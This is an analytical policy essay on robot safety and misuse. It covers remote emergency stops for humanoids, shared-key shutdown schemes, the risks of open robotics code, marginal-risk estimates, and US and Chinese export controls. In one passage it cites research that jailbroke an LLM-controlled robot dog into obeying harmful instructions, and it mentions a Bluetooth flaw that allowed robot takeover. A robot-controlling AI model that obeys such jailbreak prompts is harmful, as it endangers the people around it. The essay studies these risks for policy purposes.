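A robot that balances is hard to shut down remotely. An emergency stop on many factory machines cuts the power, but a humanoid would fall over. *Toward Certified Functional Safety for Industrial Humanoid Robots* (2026) compares a Unitree G1 with a conventional safety system in which two switches cut the power. The switches are expected to fail dangerously about 1.45 times per billion hours of operation, or once in 79,000 years. The G1 instead has to receive a radio signal, interrupt its movement and keep its balance. Nobody has certified its computer or balancing software for this, or established how often the stop would fail. A drone similarly has to land before it switches off.

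The robot also has to receive the command. A hijacker might block the connection or replace the software. Bethel and colleagues recommend digitally signed updates, so that a robot can reject software without a valid signature. They also recommend hardware that can prove which software is running. Governments could require these features through the mandatory testing and certification that Perlo and colleagues propose. The rules could let owners add their own signing keys, to keep robots open to research. Someone who builds a robot at home could still leave these features out.

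Abuse is the most serious objection. A government could stop the robots of a newspaper, a striking union or an opposition party. A manufacturer could disable a customer's machines over a disputed bill, or on its government's orders during a war. A hacker who got into the system could stop every hospital robot at once. Designers could limit the damage by letting the channel stop a robot but not steer it, and by keeping a public record of each use.

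They could also divide control. Suppose the manufacturer, the owner and an independent regulator each held a key, and a shutdown needed any two. If an attacker had a 1% chance of stealing any one key, and each theft were independent, the chance of getting at least two would be:

3 × 0.01² × 0.99 + 0.01³ ≈ 0.03%

If each key holder were unreachable 5% of the time, the system would fail in about 0.7% of emergencies, compared with 5% for a single key holder. Sharing control could therefore make the system safer and more reliable if the key holders were independent, but in a coup they might not be. A head of state who owned the robots and appointed the regulator would control two of the three keys and could prevent a shutdown of those robots. If the same regulator also held a key to the robots of the army's remaining loyal units, and the manufacturer gave in, the head of state could shut those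 down too.

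## What would restricting robotics code achieve?

Restricting robot parts would do little to stop a few people from misusing small drones. Restricting software might do more if those people lack good code. Righetti and Boulanin (2026), in *Is open robotics innovation a threat to international peace and security?*, want roboticists to take more care over what they publish. Righetti is a roboticist at New York University, and Boulanin works at the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute. They argue that only a few well-resourced actors, such as states, can produce nuclear or biological weapons, while any motivated person or group can build a mobile weapon from open designs, open software and shop-bought parts.

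### Open software in weapons

Righetti and Boulanin give several examples of open software that armed groups have adopted:

- Many Ukrainian companies use Betaflight, free flight-control software for multirotor drones, in their attack drones.
- The Islamic State has used open ground-control software with commercial drones, partly to get around no-fly zones.
- ROS, a civilian middleware project, now has a military version called ROS-M.
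- The American and Chinese militaries have reportedly used Llama, Meta's open language model.

They stress that military use isn't necessarily misuse. Only the Islamic State case involves terrorism, and that group once governed territory, so it is weak evidence of what a lone attacker could do. The examples also don't establish how many fewer weapons there would be without open code. Ukrainian and Russian units also flew DJI drones, which run closed software.

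The most worrying detail is that open software helped the group get past no-fly zones. But the maker of closed software can also choose to remove such safeguards. In January 2025, DJI replaced most of its American no-fly zones with warnings that a pilot can dismiss.

Righetti and Boulanin also describe general robot models as increasingly "misuse-ready", because a model that works on many robots leaves less engineering for the user. They are probably right about the trend, but the 15 teams that had 48 hours to make an open model work on real robots found that it still required a lot of engineering.

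### The risk matrix and the roadmap

Righetti and Boulanin suggest that developers estimate the risk of a release before they publish it. The likelihood of misuse depends on how mature the work is, how its developers share it and how much skill it takes to reuse. They consider drone flight software riskier than an open surgical robot, for example, because it is easier to misuse directly and a drone can do harm over a wider area. The developer rates likelihood and severity from 1 to 3 and multiplies them:

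risk score = likelihood × severity

The developer can publish if the score is low, but might release less, hold the work back or alert the authorities if it is higher.

The matrix is easy to use but crude. An unlikely massacre (1 × 3) gets the same score as a frequent nuisance (3 × 1), and the paper labels that score medium in its grid but low in its key. A developer who worries about rare disasters would need a wider scale for severity.

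Righetti and Boulanin's roadmap has four parts. Universities would teach robotics students about misuse, and funders and conferences would reward or require risk assessments. The field would screen its riskiest papers and ask people to identify themselves and state a purpose before they download high-risk code. Roboticists would also agree on uses that are off limits. Righetti and Boulanin oppose closing research indiscriminately because they think it would do great damage, and they hope self-regulation will prevent clumsier laws. They also want someone to record real cases of misuse, which may be their most useful suggestion because the argument currently rests on a handful of examples.

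### Does openness make robots more secure?

Palma argues for openness by comparing robotics with cryptography, where published ciphers proved more secure than secret ones because outsiders could attack them and report the flaws. No study seems to compare security flaws in open and closed robot software across many products, but the individual cases suggest that secrecy gives little protection.

Robey and colleagues tricked a Unitree Go2 robot dog into obeying harmful instructions, even though they could only send it commands and see its replies. They describe the attack in *Jailbreaking LLM-Controlled Robots*, which Righetti and Boulanin cite.

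In September 2025, security researchers disclosed a flaw in the Bluetooth setup of several Unitree robots, including the G1 humanoid. A nearby attacker could take complete control of a robot, which could then infect other robots within range. Keeping the software closed neither prevented the flaw nor stopped outsiders from finding it, so secrecy may hinder auditors less than Palma suggests, at least when they can buy the robot.

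Open projects are vulnerable in a different way, because strangers can contribute to them. In 2024, someone who had spent about two years gaining a volunteer's trust slipped a backdoor into XZ Utils, a compression tool in many versions of Linux. An engineer at another organisation noticed that logins had become half a second slower, investigated, and found the backdoor before most users had installed it. Open code helped him trace the problem, but he noticed it by luck. Righetti and Boulanin report that most users of ROS and its industrial version admit to investing too little in security, so many open robot programs probably get no serious audit.

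Audits also address only flaws. They don't help when the software works as intended and the user has bad intentions.

Palma's other main worry is concentrated power. If one company ran every household robot through a central service, a single failure or change of policy could disable them all, and recordings from people's homes would go to the company by default. Perlo and colleagues warn that people inside a company or government could use such data to follow someone around the clock and suppress dissent. Open software would let owners run their robots without the company. But it wouldn't give anyone else a fleet, and a company or ruler with 100,000 robots can download the same code.

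### The marginal risk of three releases

Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024), in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, found that many disputes over open AI models came from people making different assumptions about misuse. They recommend estimating the marginal risk of a release. *Towards a Framework for Openness in Foundation Models* (2024) lists their six steps:

1. Specify the threat.
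2. Estimate the risk that exists without open models.
3. Identify the defences that already exist.
4. Gather evidence of what the release would add.
5. Work out how hard it would be to defend against that addition.
6. State the assumptions and uncertainties.

A made-up example shows why existing alternatives matter so much. Suppose an attacker has a 90% chance of getting a drone, a 10% chance of getting a weapon without being caught, and a 20% chance of getting the necessary software to work. If these chances are independent:

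chance of success = 0.9 × 0.1 × 0.2 = 1.8%

Then someone publishes a ready-made program that raises the last chance to 80%:

chance of success = 0.9 × 0.1 × 0.8 = 7.2%

The release quadruples the risk, even though the weapon was always the hardest step. This weakens the argument that code adds little danger because hardware is the bottleneck. An attacker's chance of success depends on every step, unlike a factory's output, which depends mainly on its scarcest input. If similar programs were already public and the attacker started with a 70% chance of succeeding at the software step, the same release would raise the overall chance of success only from 6.3% to 7.2%.

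A new walking controller is close to that last case. Unitree's robots can already walk when they arrive, and researchers have published many controllers. A better controller can still make a difference. The heat-aware policy, for example, kept a loaded Go2 walking for 174 minutes instead of 19. An army might value the extra endurance, but someone who wants to carry 5 kg across a city has easier ways to do it.

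A general manipulation model is harder to judge, because harmful and harmless tasks use the same movements. The best open models still fail more than half of the simulated tasks in RoboLab-120, and anyone can pay to use stronger closed ones. The main advantage of an open model is that no provider can see what the robot is doing or cut off its access. That would matter most to someone who already controlled many robots, such as an official building a private force. The marginal risk should therefore grow as the models improve and robots become more common.

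Mature software that lets a drone follow a chosen person or vehicle by itself would probably add the most risk. The drone is cheap, and software that replaces the pilot works without a radio link, so jamming wouldn't stop it. Consumer drones can already follow people to film them, and researchers have published many of the components, so the added risk depends on how much work a release leaves to do. A documented package that runs on common hobby hardware leaves much less integration and testing than a paper about visual tracking.

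| Release | What people have without it | What it adds | Marginal risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Walking controller | Robots that already walk, and many public controllers | Somewhat better walking | Low |
| General manipulation model | Stronger closed models for rent | Use that no provider can monitor or stop | Low now, but likely to rise |
| Mature target-following software | Filming features and separate research components | Less need for pilots and radio links | Highest of the three |

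These ratings are judgements, since nobody seems to have measured the difference. Researchers could test the third case safely by asking programmers to get a drone to film a moving volunteer. Half the programmers would get the complete package, and the rest would get only what was already public. If both groups finished in about the same time, withholding the package would achieve little.

### What the law allows

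The American Export Administration Regulations generally exempt software once its developer has made it available to the public with no restrictions on passing it on, for example by posting it on an open website. The Wassenaar Arrangement's control list also exempts software in the public domain. The American exemption does not cover some encryption software, or files that a 3D printer or machine tool can use directly to make a gun's frame or receiver. Software designed for weapons comes under separate, stricter rules. A public program that follows a cyclist for a film crew would therefore probably be exempt, while similar code written for a missile might not be.

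The government could narrow the exemption for published software, but American courts might object. In the 1990s, Daniel Bernstein, a mathematics student at Berkeley, wanted to publish an encryption program. The State Department said he needed an arms-export licence, and Bernstein sued. A district judge ruled in 1996 that source code is speech. In 1999, an appeals panel ruled two to one that the licensing system was an unlawful prior restraint, meaning it made people get permission before they could speak.

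The victory was limited. The appeals court withdrew the panel's decision so that more judges could rehear the case. The government then relaxed its encryption rules, and the case ended without a new ruling on the question. The panel had also limited its decision to source code that programmers use to express ideas. In 2001, a different appeals court agreed that code is speech but upheld a ban on posting a program that unlocked DVDs, because of what the program did.

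On that reasoning, a narrow rule about targeting software might survive a legal challenge, but a licence requirement for robotics research in general almost certainly wouldn't. It is less clear that publishing model weights counts as speech, because they consist of billions of numbers that nobody can read as an explanation.

China's commerce ministry (MOFCOM) also exempted technology already public through open-source release or academic papers when it proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies on 16 October 2026, in *商务部 科技部公告2026年第48号* (2026) ("Announcement No. 48"). The strictest measures are bans on exporting models trained on key sensitive national data and on exporting agents that serve defence or core government work, according to Global Times' *China adds 40 technologies in AI, biomedicine and PV for export controls* (2026). AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports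 amid US rivalry* (2026) reports that the draft also covers restricted models that companies deploy abroad, but not access through a programming interface.

The announcement lists large models, agents, computing clusters and information processing, but not robots. 荣 (2026), in *跑不了了，中国“AI禁令”震动全球* ("No Escape: China's 'AI Ban' Shakes the World"), says one threshold for large models is two trillion parameters, about 74 times the size of the robot model Praxis-1. The draft might still cover some closed robot software indirectly, because it would restrict systems that can coordinate at least 60 AI agents. 荣 also notes that the open model DeepSeek-V4-Pro would be exempt from the restrictions despite ranking among the world's ten best, while the closed ERNIE 5.0 would not.

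Under a separate Chinese rule, exporters will need licences for some legged robots from 29 December 2026 (Stan, 2026, *China robot export controls reach legged robots, joints and AI tools*). A four-legged robot needs a licence if it meets any of several thresholds, such as weighing 80 kg with its battery, running at 20 km/h or jumping 60 cm. The ministry justified the controls by saying that armies can use the covered items for reconnaissance and bomb disposal (Xinhua, 2026, *China to impose export controls on certain legged robot-related items*).

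The hardware part leaves out two-legged robots, unless they can join together into a controlled machine. But the software part covers operating systems, simulators and training systems specially designed for any legged robot. A Chinese company could apparently export a humanoid without a licence but need one to export the simulator for training it. The official announcement exempts motion-control know-how for basic research but doesn't mention open-source software. Unless a general exemption applies, a Chinese laboratory might need a licence to post such a simulator online. The software controls restrict much more code than marginal risk would justify, because most legged-robot software adds little to what people can already do.

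### Does partial release survive copying?

Righetti and Boulanin list several options for developers between publishing everything and publishing nothing, including staged release, vetted access, reduced versions and licences that forbid certain uses. Published code can't be recalled, though, and a copy on a server abroad may be out of a government's reach, so each option works only as long as the sensitive part stays private.

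Staged release delays wider access. OpenAI released its language model GPT-2 in stages during 2019 and withheld the largest version until November while it watched for misuse. Two researchers published their own version in August, trained with about $50,000 worth of cloud computing. A delay of a few months can be useful if defenders know what to expect and can prepare for it.

Vetted access can fail even faster. Meta gave its first Llama model only to approved researchers in February 2023, and someone posted the weights online about a week later. Righetti and Boulanin compare vetting to the checks DNA manufacturers carry out, but every DNA order goes through a manufacturer, whereas one approved user can copy a program for everyone else.

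Vetting works better if the model stays on the developer's computers and robots send their camera images to it. The developer can then refuse a suspicious customer or close an account later. But outside researchers can't inspect the model fully, and the robot stops working properly if it loses its connection. This arrangement also creates the central service that Palma fears.

A developer can also publish a method but withhold the trained weights or the data. The resulting delay depends on how much work it takes to rebuild them. A walking policy trained entirely in simulation is fairly easy to recreate. A manipulation model may need thousands of hours of recordings from real robots, so withholding its weights would cause a longer delay.

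Licences mostly restrain people who could be hurt by a lawsuit or by losing the supplier's support. Boston Dynamics forbids customers from arming its robots and can refuse to service or update a machine if they do. The developer of open software has much less leverage, because a user who already has a working copy can ignore the licence and do without updates. Still, a licence could stop an established company from building a weapon with the code, since the developer could sue.

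Export rules can discourage developers from vetting who uses their software. The American exemption usually covers a program posted for everyone, but it may not apply if the developer vets each user. The practical burden may be small, because most civilian robot software can go to most countries without a licence. Governments that want developers to vet users could remove that burden by extending the exemption to vetted releases.

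### Where rules on code and hardware need each other

Enforcing a rule that large fleets may run only approved software requires hardware that checks digital signatures and someone to approve the software and protect the signing keys. Regulators could limit this requirement to large commercial fleets, so that students could still change the code on a single robot.

Published designs can also weaken controls on parts. If governments limited sales of strain-wave drives, a builder could print the Berkeley humanoid's gears from a downloaded file and accept the extra slack. The American exception for gun files addresses the same problem, because someone who can print a gun can avoid a seller who would have checked them. Extending the exception to robot gears would make little sense, since the designs are already public and gears have many harmless uses.

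China's legged-robot rule controls both joints and the knowledge needed to design them. If it covered only the joints, a foreign company could license the design and make them in its own country, much as Russian buyers got around controls on drone motors by acquiring production lines. The rule applies to joints that are designed for controlled robots and produce more than 200 N·m, and more than 100 N·m per kilogram. That threshold is too high to affect hobbyists, since the strongest actuator in the open humanoid Arcadian produces 40 N·m.
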